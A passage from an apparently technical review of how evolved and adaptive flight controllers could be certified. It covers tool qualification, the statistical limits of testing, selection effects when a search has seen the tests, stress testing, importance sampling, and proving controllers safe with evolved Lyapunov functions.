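Learning in flight is also difficult because good control produces little useful data. When the error is close to zero, the controller makes only tiny corrections, and sensor noise hides their effects. The learning algorithm may then fit the noise and spoil good settings. Small, deliberate control movements give the algorithm better data but make the control less steady. Designers can also switch off learning while the error is small, though Jacklin finds such fixes difficult to verify by analysis.

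He describes gain scheduling as the established alternative. Engineers choose a set of gains for each flight condition in advance, and the flight computer looks up the right set. Engineers can test every set before approval, so a genetic algorithm could choose the gains without adding any adaptation in service. This works for conditions that designers can list, but damage can take too many forms to list.

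Rushby's list of difficulties in *Certification for Adaptive Controls* begins with the crash of an X-15 rocket plane, which killed its pilot and which he blames on adaptive control. He points out that the controller and the mechanism that adjusts it share the control task and can interfere with each other, and that engineers can't verify stability against a model of the aircraft if the controller learns that model in flight. He thinks advanced control theory could overcome both problems, but he offers no such remedy for the last item on his list, that an adaptive controller is not "a deterministic implementation of a fixed algorithm".

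Rushby and Jacklin seem to contradict each other, probably because they use the word differently. Jacklin treats the learned values as part of the controller's state, so the same state and inputs give the same output. Rushby is concerned with whether the control law in flight is the one engineers specified and checked, which it no longer is once the controller has learned.

Rushby's *A Safety-Case Approach For Certifying Adaptive Systems* (2009) proposes judging adaptive systems by a safety case, an explicit argument that links evidence to claims about safety. A developer could then try to prove that the aircraft is safe for any values the controller might learn, so that learning affects only performance. The invented engine, for example, is stable at any fixed positive gains, but the proof would also have to cover gains that change during the response, because rapid changes can destabilise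 a loop that is stable at every fixed setting. Rushby admits that it is hard to tell a good safety case from a flawed one, and reports that a colleague found flaws in several examples.

The underlying difficulty is that civil certification assumes engineers completely specify and verify a system's correct behaviour before it operates, according to *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Systems* (Bhattacharyya, Cofer and colleagues, 2015), a NASA study by Rockwell Collins and SIFT. Freezing a controller makes this possible in principle, though a complicated one may still be too hard to verify. In a conference paper with the same title, Bhattacharyya and colleagues offer strategies for certifying adaptive systems, claiming only that these "may make it possible". Later work has often dealt with the easier case of frozen systems. A 2024 NASA report on evidence for certifying learned aircraft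 components mainly covers networks that engineers train beforehand and then fix.

### The FAA-sponsored study's two verdicts

The study by Wilkinson and colleagues, which the FAA sponsored but does not treat as policy, appears to contradict itself. One passage all but rules out genetic programming for adaptive systems in civil aircraft because it cannot guarantee results. Another says engineers would verify evolved candidates much as they would a fixed neural network. The passages are consistent because the first is about systems that adapt in service and the second is about adaptation during development.

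The discouraging passage comes from a survey of algorithms that enable a system to adapt. The study's definition of adaptive systems includes those that adapt only during design, so the passage alone could apply to searches run during design or in flight. But according to a later chapter on safety, the benefit of genetic algorithms is that they propose new designs, mainly during development, which engineers would then verify. The passage therefore makes most sense as a judgment about searches run in flight.

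A search without guaranteed results is much more dangerous in flight than during development. After an aircraft is damaged, the search might have a few seconds to find a workable controller, and the aircraft could crash if the search failed. During development, engineers can run it again. If three runs in ten find nothing acceptable, the chance that ten independent runs all fail is 0.3¹⁰, or about six in a million.

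Neither passage amounts to a trial certification. Both come from the first phase of the study, which NASA's Langley Research Center did. In the second phase, Honeywell worked through the objectives of DO-178C for one adaptive flight controller. Honeywell left out genetic algorithms, because they seemed extremely difficult to model, and systems that engineers train beforehand and then freeze. It therefore did not examine how a frozen evolved controller would meet the objectives.

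The closest example in the study is an aircraft fuel gauge. Goodrich and Barron Associates replaced a large table that converted sensor signals into fuel levels with a small neural network. They trained the network on data from a detailed model of the fuel system, fixed its weights and tested it on separate data. They also proved limits on how its output could vary between the tested points. Wilkinson and colleagues ask for sound training data, independent test data and an analysis that covers every input the gauge could receive. They do not ask developers to show that they could repeat the training, even though training of this kind usually starts from random weights.

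### Verifying the output of an untrusted tool

The rules for software tools support the same approach. Under DO-178C, developers who use a tool to eliminate, reduce or automate a required step without verifying its output must qualify the tool, which means showing that it can be trusted for that job. The companion standard DO-330 defines five tool qualification levels. The strictest, TQL-1, covers tools that could insert an error into level A software. The least strict, TQL-5, covers most checking tools, which could miss an error but not create one.

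Compilers, which turn source code into machine code, are a familiar example. Developers usually leave them unqualified and test the machine code instead. At level A they also check any machine code they cannot trace to the source code. A developer could treat a genetic algorithm the same way, as an untrusted source of designs.

Qualifying the search itself would achieve little, because a genetic algorithm that selects, crosses and mutates candidates as specified can still return a bad controller. A language model would be even harder to qualify, because nobody can specify in advance which programs it should propose.

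Developers who do not trust the search have to rely on whatever checks its results. A simulator or proof program that replaces a required check will itself need qualification. Wilkinson and colleagues saw no need to change the guidance on tools, but they expected that a tool meant to simulate every operating condition of an adaptive system would be difficult to qualify.

### When the checks are incomplete

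The tool argument is sound if engineers can verify the output completely, as they can for two gains in a simple loop, but it is weaker for a large program or network. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (2021) contrasts traditional programming, in which people write the rules, with machine learning, which derives them from data. Engineers can compare a compiler's output with the source program, but a search starts only from a score and some trials, so its result may contain design decisions not covered by any requirement.

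When checking is incomplete, the origin of a controller also affects how much confidence an approval deserves. Let g be the share of submitted designs that are sound, and let m be the chance that verification misses the fault in an unsound one. If every sound design passes, the share of approved designs that are faulty is

(1 − g) · m / [ g + (1 − g) · m ]

Suppose verification misses 1 per cent of faulty designs. If 90 per cent of the designs engineers submit are sound, about 0.1 per cent of the approved designs will be faulty. If only 1 per cent of the candidates a search submits are sound, about half of those approved by the same verification will be faulty. These figures are hypothetical, and a good search may do much better. But a design's origin is irrelevant only if verification misses no faulty designs, as the tool argument assumes.

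A developer can reduce the problem by screening candidates with other checks first and sending only a few to final verification. The developer should also report how many failed final verification. An authority would have good reason to look more closely at a controller that passed after 30 others had failed. If the developer feeds each failure back into the search, the search may tune later candidates to pass those particular checks, so the developer should keep at least one check out of the search.

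### Changing an approved controller

A fully verified controller may still need to change. Under the systems standard ARP4754A, developers first analyze the impact of the change, including its effect on the original safety assessments, then confirm or update that analysis after verifying the change. Traceability shows which requirements and tests are affected when a programmer edits one line, but if a designer changes the score and runs a new search, the new program may share no lines with the old one.

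Suppose the approved governor cuts the fuel when speed exceeds 1.03. A new search might return a formula that instead reduces the fuel gradually as speed rises. It might work equally well, but the engineers' justification for the old condition and their tests of its logic would no longer apply. They could reuse tests based on the requirements, such as checking that speed never exceeds the target by more than 5 per cent, but would have to run them again. Chance alone can change the design even when the requirements stay the same. In a steel-rolling study, results varied across 52 runs of the search.

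Developers can avoid much of this disruption by keeping the new search close to the approved design. They can start it from that design, penalise every change or let it alter only certain parts. Suppose an airline wants a slightly calmer throttle, so the designer raises the factor in the engine's cost function from 0.1 to 0.12.

| What the search may change | Kp | Ki | Cost with the new factor |
|---|---|---|---|
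| Nothing, keeping the approved gains | 4.0 | 2.3 | 0.260 |
| The proportional gain | 3.1 | 2.3 | 0.250 |
| Both gains | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.247 |

Changing only the proportional gain achieves about three-quarters of the possible improvement. Engineers would still have to repeat the tests of the engine's response, because each gain affects the whole response. They could keep the evidence about the program's structure and running time, which does not depend on the values of the gains.

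A small change to a program, such as replacing "and" with "or", can have a large effect on its behaviour. As well as counting changed lines, the developer should therefore compare the commands that the old and new programs give across many states and investigate the largest differences. Engineers who understand the program may be able to change it without another search. For instance, they could tighten the overspeed limit by lowering 1.03 to 1.02 by hand and then repeat the affected tests.

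### Seeds, logs and retired language models

Developers may also want to repeat the original search. An exact repeat may require the original computers as well as the same seed, software and settings, because a tiny rounding difference can decide which of two nearly equal candidates becomes a parent, and every later generation may then be different. The same can happen if several processors return their scores in a different order.

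Certification doesn't depend on being able to repeat the search. DO-178C requires developers to archive the source code and control the tools that turn it into the program on the aircraft. An evolved formula is itself the source code, so developers can rebuild the program without the genetic algorithm. Repeating the search would be more useful after an accident, or if engineers found an error in the simulator and wanted to know how it affected the design.

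An engineer can answer many of these questions from good logs, without repeating the search. If the developer saves every candidate with its parents and score, the engineer can find out when a puzzling condition first appeared and whether the score rose with it. A log of 100 generations of 1,000 candidates, at one kilobyte per candidate, would take up only about 100 megabytes.

Logs matter more when a language model guides the search. The lunar-landing search used GPT-4o, which runs on OpenAI's computers, so nobody could repeat the search if OpenAI withdrew the model. Even while a model is available, the same request can produce a different program, because language models usually generate text partly at random.

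A developer who has saved every request and reply can replay the search without the model and score the same candidates in a corrected simulator. The replay can't show what the model would have proposed if the scores or requirements had been different. To find that out, the developer would have to run the same model again, which is possible if its weights are public and the developer has kept a copy. Otherwise a later search would have to use another model, which might propose quite different programs. Aircraft often stay in service for decades, so a developer should plan for the model's withdrawal and choose a program that engineers can maintain by hand.

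## How much can testing show?

Once engineers have stopped changing the best controller a search has found, they can run it through thousands of scenarios and count its failures. If it never fails, they can use a short formula to calculate how strongly the result supports its reliability. The evidence is weaker if the search already used the same scenarios for scoring.

### The sample-size formula

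Let p be the failure probability that an engineer wants to rule out. Each test draws a scenario independently from the conditions of real use. A controller that fails in a share p of those scenarios passes n tests in a row with probability

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

For 95 per cent confidence, the engineer picks n so that this probability is one in twenty:

n = ln(20)/p ≈ 3/p

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the engineer can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below one in 1,000. The 95 per cent means that a worse controller would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of passing every test. It is not the probability that the controller is good, which also depends on what the engineer knew beforehand. An engineer who plans from the start to tolerate one failure needs about 4.7/p tests to claim, with the same confidence, a failure probability below p.

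| Claim | Failure-free evidence needed | Time on one test unit |
|---|---|---|
| Shut-off function fails less than once in 100 demands (SIL 2) | 300 demands | 5 hours, at a minute each |
| Shut-off function fails less than once in 10,000 demands (SIL 4) | 30,000 demands | 3 weeks, at a minute each |
| Major failure, below 10⁻⁵ per hour | 300,000 hours | 34 years |
| Catastrophic failure, below 10⁻⁹ per hour | 3 billion hours | 342,000 years |

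Statistical testing is a practical way to check the logic of an emergency valve that acts on demand. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends this testing at SIL 4, but also states that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

Even an aircraft fleet's entire service life is too short to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour. At that rate, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, put the chance of at least one failure at about one in ten for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The fleet would fly roughly 100 million hours in that time, a thirtieth of the hours needed to support the claim.

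### The infeasibility argument

Butler and Finelli of NASA made the same case, also in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system would run for about 10¹⁰ hours on average before failing, so a test would have to run for an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

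They found an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. If a program makes one decision a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time drops to 1.3 years. But a flight controller reads its sensors ten or more times a second, so the exception does not apply to it.

Repairing faults as they appear and extrapolating the improvement does not help enough either. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend held, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems,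 about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini also approached the problem with Bayesian statistics, which starts from a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it with the test results. For an observer with no useful prior belief, the chance that a system will run for another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is

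t₀/(t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one half. An even chance of a billion more failure-free hours would require a billion failure-free hours first.

Strong prior belief could close the gap, and one source of it is the record of the development method. If a method has succeeded in all n of its past uses, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so twenty successes without a failure would give about 95 per cent. Evolved controllers have nothing like that record, since the two that flew on helicopters both showed faults.

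Another source of evidence is diversity: separate teams write several versions of a program, and the system compares their outputs. Experiments found that this improves reliability, but much less than it would if the versions failed independently, because some inputs are hard for every team. Two controllers from separate runs of a genetic algorithm would have a similar weakness if both runs used the same simulator. Mathematical proof is a third source, but a proof covers a description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining all this evidence would raise confidence, but not enough.

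### Replies and prior evidence

Some engineers responded that probabilities do not suit design faults, so regulators should stop asking for them. Others took the argument as support for certifying software by its development process, as aviation does. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reject both positions. They think settling disagreements about which development practices make accidents rarer requires probabilities, and they complain that nobody collects the evidence, such as how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false. They also deny having set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

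Faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, as Littlewood and Strigini accept. Ten thousand processors, each running a simulator a thousand times faster than real time, would get through three billion simulated hours in under a fortnight. The main doubts then concern the test equipment and the oracle, the program or person that decides whether each result was correct.

They would also now put more weight on the probability that software contains no dangerous faults. If engineers have good grounds for 90 per cent confidence that it contains none, the software has at least a 90 per cent chance of surviving the fleet's 100 million hours. An observer with no prior belief and 1,000 failure-free test hours would put that chance at 0.001 per cent. A short formula that engineers can analyse completely is a better candidate for such confidence than a large network.

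Using prior belief as evidence is risky, however, because an assessor who has to supply a complete probability distribution may build in assumptions that nobody can justify. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) credits Bishop and colleagues with conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which avoids this problem. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, and CBI finds the least favourable distribution consistent with those statements.

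Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied CBI to self-driving cars. Let θ be the confidence, before road testing, that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The claim is that the rate is below p, a less demanding figure than ε. In the worst case, the rate is exactly ε with probability θ and p otherwise. After n clean miles, confidence in the claim is

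θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [ θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ ]

Setting this to 95 per cent gives approximately

n = ln[ 19(1 − θ)/θ ] / (p − ε)

They took p as the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles and ε as a hundredth of that. The classical formula requires 275 million miles without a death. CBI requires 69 million if θ is 90 per cent, but 476 million if θ is 10 per cent. However long the test, CBI cannot support a claim stricter than ε.

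The same equation shows that this helps little with catastrophic failures in aircraft. If p is 10⁻⁹ per hour, ε is a hundred times lower and prior confidence is 90 per cent, engineers would still need about 755 million clean hours to reach 95 per cent confidence. A generous test programme of a million clean hours would only raise confidence from 94.995 to 95 per cent, so nearly all the assurance would have to exist before the test began.

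The equation also matters when a developer replaces an approved controller with the result of a new search. Zhao and colleagues considered a car whose old version had driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. If the assessor is 99 per cent confident of this, it needs about 19 million, and at 80 per cent it needs about 170 million.

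*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much more testing cautious assumptions can require. To claim a 99 per cent chance that software will handle its next 46 demands, an assessor who treats all failure probabilities as equally likely beforehand needs to see 4,602 demands without a failure. An assessor who assigns probabilities only to three broad ranges, and assumes the worst within each, needs 46,861. If the software fails once, the totals rise to 9,229 and 52,320. With vaguer prior beliefs, no number of later successes can support the claim after a single failure.

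### When the search has seen the tests

All these formulas assume that somebody chose the controller before running the tests. A search breaks this assumption if it picks the controller because it passed. Suppose 1,000 candidates each fail in 1 per cent of scenarios. Any one of them passes 300 random tests with probability

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

so on average about 49 of the 1,000 pass every test. An engineer who sees only the winner's perfect record would apply the 3/p rule and claim a failure probability below 1 per cent, although no candidate is that good. This is the selection effect that inflates noisy scores, now in a record of passes and failures.

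If the developer wrote all 1,000 candidates before running any test, about 990 tests would be enough. The chance that any of them passes by luck is then at most 1,000 · 0.99⁹⁹⁰, which is just under 5 per cent. A genetic algorithm doesn't work like that, because each generation depends on earlier scores. The calculation has to include every controller that the search could have produced:

1. Before the search, fix a notation in which b bits describe any allowed controller. There are then at most 2ᵇ controllers.
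2. Call a controller bad if it fails in a share p or more of scenarios. A given bad controller passes n random tests with probability at most e^(−pn).
3. The chance that at least one bad controller passes is therefore at most 2ᵇ · e^(−pn).
4. Set this to one in twenty and solve for n.

The result is

n = (b ln 2 + ln 20)/p

If no bad controller can pass the tests, it does not matter how the search found the winning one. If the tests played no part in the search, only ln(20)/p of them are needed. For a failure probability of p = 0.001 and a controller encoded in b = 200 bits, that means about 3,000 tests, compared with about 142,000 if the search used them.

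| Controller | Bits | Tests the search has seen | Fresh tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gains at 8 bits each | 16 | 14,000 | 3,000 |
| Formula of 25 typed characters | 200 | 142,000 | 3,000 |
| Network of 41 numbers at 8 bits each | 328 | 230,000 | 3,000 |
| Network of 41 numbers at 32 bits each | 1,312 | 912,000 | 3,000 |

Short controllers need fewer tests because there are fewer possible short controllers. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible controllers and the opportunities for a bad one to pass by luck, so about 690 more tests are needed when p is 0.001. A perfect score on familiar tests is weaker evidence for a long controller, though the controller is not necessarily less safe. An engineer may remove useless code from the winner before counting its bits, since its behaviour stays the same, provided that the limit on b was set before the search.

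The bound is pessimistic because a real search reaches only a tiny fraction of the possible controllers. Even so, fresh tests take less work in every row of the table. They stay fresh only if nobody uses the results to choose or adjust a controller. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, propose that a separate quality or certification team hold a "certification set" that the developers never see. They also want records showing that no example from it was used in development.

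Each further attempt gives a bad controller another chance to pass, even if the test scenarios are new every time. If ten bad controllers in succession each face 3,000 new scenarios, the chance that at least one passes is up to 40 per cent. To keep that chance to 5 per cent over ten attempts, a developer needs to run ln(200)/p tests on each controller, or about 5,300 for a failure rate p of 1 in 1,000.

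### Using search to find failures

A genetic algorithm can also help test a controller. The controller stays fixed, and the candidates are scenarios, which score higher the closer they bring it to failure. *Supporting Validation of UAV Sense-and-Avoid Algorithms with Agent-Based Simulation and Evolutionary Search* (Zou, 2016) applied this method to software that keeps drones from colliding. Each scenario was a list of numbers describing an encounter, including the drones' speeds and relative positions.

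Zou's search found challenging encounters more effectively and with less effort than random testing. This was true for both a prototype of ACAS XU, the drone version of ACAS X, and ORCA-3D, which keeps several drones apart at once. In one ORCA-3D example, nine drones met at random without an incident, but the evolutionary search produced an incident with only four. In earlier trials on a simpler algorithm, some of the collisions that the search found would not have happened if the drone had turned slightly faster, so a designer would know what to change. A non-random method that systematically divides up the range of scenarios did slightly better than the evolutionary search in easy cases and worse in hard ones.

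A search's advantage over random testing depends on whether the score rises as tests get closer to a failure. Suppose an encounter is described by six numbers, and the drones collide only if each number lies in one particular tenth of its range. Random testing needs a million simulations on average to find a collision. If the score rises whenever one more number is right, a search can find the right values one at a time, in about 60 simulations. If the score stays flat until all six are right, the search also needs about a million. The overflow in Feldt's aircraft-braking simulator was this kind of abrupt fault.

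Adaptive stress testing looks for failures that are likely as well as possible. At each step of a simulation, a reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors. It earns a reward for causing a failure and loses points for using improbable disturbances. For example, a controller might fail after a single gust of five standard deviations, or after three consecutive gusts of two. If gusts follow a bell curve, the relative likelihood of the two sequences is

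e^(−3·2²/2) / e^(−5²/2) = e^6.5 ≈ 665

in favour of the three smaller gusts, so the method would report those. An engineer should probably repair that weakness first.

In *Certification Considerations for Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Software*, Hochwarth, Lee and colleagues (2021) consider how manufacturers could use the method in certification. They recommend it for complete systems in a simulated environment, because parts that pass their own tests can still fail in combination. Prototype trials on flight management software had uncovered errors in unusual cases. They conclude that the method appears compatible with DO-178C and with Overarching Properties, a proposed alternative built on a few general principles. Their argument concerns finding errors, so a certification authority would still need other evidence of how rare the remaining errors are.

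A search that finds no failure does not supply that evidence. The search deliberately picks unusual scenarios, so engineers cannot use the number of scenarios in the 3/p formula. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction between debug testing, which looks for faults to repair, and acceptance testing, which samples the conditions of real use. Covering every category of scenario does not give a failure probability either, unless the tester knows how often each category occurs. Zhao and colleagues also warn that finding more faults may not make a vehicle much safer. Repairing many faults that each appear once in 5,000 years may achieve less than repairing a few that each appear every five years, and random testing tends to find the frequent ones first. In their models, neither debug testing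 nor random testing is always better.

### Estimating rare failures

Importance sampling can estimate the probability of failure from simulations of unusual conditions. The tester draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur in service, then gives failures in those conditions less weight to compensate. If condition x has probability density f(x) in service and g(x) in the test, a failure at x counts as f(x)/g(x) instead of 1. The average over all runs, with safe runs counting as zero, estimates the failure probability in service.

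If a controller fails whenever a gust exceeds five standard deviations, and gusts follow a bell curve, the probability of failure is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ per gust. Random simulation needs about 350 million runs to estimate this probability with a relative standard error of 10 per cent. If the tester instead draws gusts from a bell curve centred on five standard deviations, and weights each failure by e^(12.5 − 5x), where x is the gust in standard deviations, about 570 runs give the same precision.

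That saving depends on knowing where the failures are. If the controller also fails in gusts of more than five standard deviations from the opposite side, the shifted test will almost never produce such a gust. The estimate will then be half the true value, and the tester will not be able to detect the error from the results. A tester can reduce this risk by first running a search for different kinds of failure, then sampling around each.

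Durand and colleagues describe a related statistical verifier that Moss and others developed. It uses Bayesian optimisation to choose informative simulations, fits a fast-running model to the results, and applies importance sampling to estimate the failure probability. Its developers demonstrated it on a simulated landing system that finds the runway by camera. They favour this approach over formal proof for large networks because it scales better.

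### Errors in the simulator and the assumed conditions

A small mistake about the conditions of use can greatly change the estimated probability of a rare event. If real gusts are 10 per cent stronger than the simulated ones, the controller in the example fails nearly ten times as often as estimated, and running more simulations with the same gusts would not correct the error. Tests that share conditions, such as 3,000 simulated landings that reuse 30 recordings of turbulence, also provide less information than the same number of independent tests. Salako and Muhammad report that small departures from independence can significantly change the results of CBI.

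The simulator may also be unable to reveal some faults. Suppose an engineer gives a controller a 50 per cent chance of having no dangerous fault, a 40 per cent chance of having one that the simulator can reveal, and a 10 per cent chance of having one that it cannot. If endless simulation reveals no fault, the second case is ruled out, and the chance of a hidden fault rises from 10 per cent to about 17 per cent (10 out of the remaining 60). Only evidence from outside the simulator, such as a trial on real hardware, can lower it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) observe that researchers still lack rigorous methods for converting a simulator's accuracy into a measure of risk, and offer only a first example of one.

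Records from real operation avoid the simulator's errors, but they have gaps. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied a monitor that either allows a self-driving car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. A log may record that the monitor was wrong without recording whether it braked needlessly or missed a danger. They show that an assessor who tries to use such a log cautiously can still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion. Even a detailed log leaves some cases uncertain. If the car brakes and nothing happens, someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually with a simulator.

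## Can an evolved controller be proved safe?

Engineers can prove some properties of some evolved controllers for every state in a stated range, which no amount of testing can do. The proof applies to a mathematical model of the plant, and so far the published examples are small. A failed proof attempt often produces a counterexample, a specific state in which the controller breaks a requirement, and the search can use that state as a new test.

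### A search that uses failed proofs

Take an invented plant with a single state variable x, which obeys

dx/dt = x² + u

where u is the command. Without control, x grows without limit from any positive start. The controller must bring x from anywhere between −3 and 3 to within 0.1 of zero, without leaving the range. To prove this, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity V whose steady decrease shows that the plant settles. For this plant V = x² is a natural choice, and it changes at the rate

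dV/dt = 2x · (x² + u)

Suppose the search tests its candidates at x = −2, −1, 1 and 1.5, and returns u = −2x. Then dV/dt = 2x² · (x − 2), which is negative at all four test states, so the candidate gets a perfect score. But at x = 2.5, dV/dt is +6.25, and x moves away from zero. This counterexample is then added to the test states.

The enlarged set of tests also guides the search. Let the score be 1/(1 + E), where E measures how far dV/dt rises above zero at the test states. The score of u = −2x drops from 1 to 0.14, while u = −2.4x scores 0.44, so the search can see that a higher gain is better. A search that also favours gentle commands might next return u = −2.6x, which passes at 2.5 but fails at 2.8, and the loop would go round again. Suppose it eventually returns u = −4x. Then

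dV/dt = 2x² · (x − 4)

The bracket is at most −1 for every x between −3 and 3. Outside the target zone, x² is at least 0.01, so V falls by at least 0.02 per second. V starts at 9 or less, so x must reach the zone within 450 seconds. The bound is crude, since the real time is at most 1.2 seconds, but this short calculation still proves that x reaches the zone from every starting point in the range.

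For harder formulas, engineers use an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, an automatic prover for statements about arithmetic. They give it the opposite of what they want to prove, in this case that dV/dt is zero or positive somewhere in the range outside the target zone. If the solver shows that no such state exists, the requirement holds. Otherwise, it returns a region from which they can draw counterexamples.

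Tests lose much of their value as evidence once a search has used them to choose a controller, because some candidate may pass by luck. A sound proof doesn't have this weakness, since it covers every state in the specified range no matter how many candidates the search tried. The search can still produce an unsafe controller that passes because of a mistake in the prover or a gap in the requirements.

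A proof can fail for a good controller if the candidate Lyapunov function V is poorly chosen. For example, a swinging pendulum with friction comes to rest, but the square of its angle rises during every upswing. Using that square as V would produce counterexamples even though the pendulum settles.

### Evolving the controller and its proof together

Since a designer rarely knows a suitable V in advance, Verdier and Mazo (2020), in *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming*, evolve V and the controller as a pair. The designer specifies a set of starting states, a safe region and a goal region inside it. The plant must reach the goal from every starting state without leaving the safe region. For a plant that changes smoothly, three conditions on V are enough to prove this:

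1. V is zero or negative at every starting state.
2. V is positive everywhere on the edge of the safe region.
3. Wherever V is zero or negative and the plant is not yet in the goal, V falls at no less than some fixed rate.

In the example above, V = x² − 5 meets all three conditions if x starts between −2 and 2. V is at most −1 at the start, equals 4 at the edges of the range, and falls by at least 0.02 per second between the edges and the goal. The plant cannot reach an edge, because V would have to rise to get there. V also cannot keep falling at that rate within a bounded region, so the plant must enter the goal. V is both a barrier, which shows that the plant avoids danger, and a Lyapunov function, which shows that it reaches the goal. Extra conditions are needed to handle sudden changes, such as a switch closing, and to prove that the plant stays in the goal.

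A grammar defines which pairs the search may build. One rule might say that a polynomial is either a constant times a product of state variables or the sum of two polynomials. Starting from such rules, the algorithm expands each symbol at random until it has complete formulas, such as V = 1.5 · s₁ · s₂ with the controller u = 2.3 · s₁. Crossover and mutation replace a branch only with another of the same grammatical type, so every new candidate also obeys the grammar. The search then runs as follows:

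1. Create a small random population of pairs, between 8 and 28 in the published cases.
2. Tune the constants in each pair with an evolution strategy, scoring the pair at 100 sample states.
3. Submit every pair that passes at all the sample states to dReal, an SMT solver that handles sines and exponentials as well as polynomials.
4. Add any counterexamples to the sample states, keeping up to 300 and dropping the oldest first.
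5. Copy the best pairs unchanged, breed new ones from parents picked by tournament from the whole population, and repeat until dReal has proved every condition or the generations run out.

The score combines testing and proof. In the version for plants with sudden changes there are six conditions, and

fitness = (1/12) · Σ wᵢ · (Tᵢ + Pᵢ)

Tᵢ measures how well the pair meets condition i at the sample states, and Pᵢ is 1 if dReal has proved the condition and 0 if not. The weight wᵢ is 1 if the pair meets all earlier conditions at every sample state, and 0 otherwise. The search therefore finds a V of the right shape before it works on how V changes. The fitness equals 1 only when dReal has proved every condition.

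dReal works to a small tolerance. When it reports that no violation exists, that is a proof, but it may also report a violation where the pair only comes close to one. Verdier and Mazo therefore make the sample tests slightly stricter than the tolerance, so that good pairs have some margin.

In an earlier version, Verdier and Mazo (2018), in *Formal Synthesis of Analytic Controllers for Sampled-Data Systems via Genetic Programming*, mostly evolved V alone. The controller chose from a fixed list of commands, picking the one with the best guaranteed fall in V until the next sensor reading. This solved 49 of 50 runs on five plants with two or three state variables. They then let the search design the commands for one of these plants, a pendulum on a cart. One result was the single formula

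u = −11.08 · angle − 13.26 · angular speed

with the command limited to between −6 and 6. A genetic algorithm had again arrived at a controller that engineers would recognise, this time with a proof.

A third version handles more complicated instructions, such as visiting three places in any order. Verdier and colleagues replaced V with reachability analysis, which computes a set that contains every path the plant could take from any starting state under any allowed disturbance. If the whole set meets the requirement, so does every path. In one example, the first controller for a car turning left gave a set that extended slightly beyond the goal, and the search used the starting state that caused this to improve the controller.

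| Plant | State variables | What the search chose | Runs solved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third-order polynomial system | 3 | V | 9 of 10 | 3.4 minutes (mean) |
| Pendulum on a cart | 2 | V and the controller | 10 of 10 | 4.5 minutes (mean) |
| Voltage converter | 2 | V, which also fixes the controller | 3 of 10 | 35 to 50 minutes |
| Nonholonomic integrator, a standard steering problem | 3 | the controller, and the constants in V | 7 of 10 | 20 minutes (mean of solved runs) |
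| Car turning left | 4 | the controller | 10 of 10 | 42 minutes (median) |
| Aircraft landing | 3 | the controller | 10 of 10 | 165 minutes (median) |

The steering problem shows why searching over structures can be useful. No continuous formula can bring this plant to rest at a single point, so designers usually use controllers that switch abruptly. Here, the controller only had to enter a small box around that point. Six of the seven successful runs used switching, but one found a plain polynomial that dReal proved meets the requirement.

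The aircraft result is the closest to a real safety problem. Verdier and colleagues proved that, from any speed between 80 and 82 metres per second at a height of 55 metres, the modelled aircraft descends to 2.5 metres or less within 18 to 20 seconds and is then sinking at no more than 0.91 metres per second. The proof allows for errors in thrust and angle of attack. An earlier method solved a similar problem by dividing the possible states into 2.26 million regions and storing commands for each in a 2.87-megabyte table. The evolved formula takes up 916 bytes, so a reviewer can print it on a page. However, the table took under 12 minutes to compute, and it allowed for measurement errors, which the evolved formula does not.

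All of these plants were small and existed only as equations. Even a rigid aircraft free to move and turn in any direction has 12 state variables, and verification soon becomes difficult as the number of variables grows. When Verdier and Mazo added the effect of periodic sensor readings to their third-order plant, they also had to include the last reading and a timer, which raised the number of variables from three to seven. In one generation, the solver exceeded its 20-second limit on every candidate, and the search had to stop.

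The search may also fail even when a solution exists, as it did in seven of the ten converter runs. It also depends on expert help: Verdier and Mazo point out that a rival method needed barrier terms added by hand to solve the converter, but they supplied a barrier term themselves. These limits don't weaken a proof once dReal has found it, but they mean a developer can't plan on getting one by a certain date.

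### Programs and fuzzy rules

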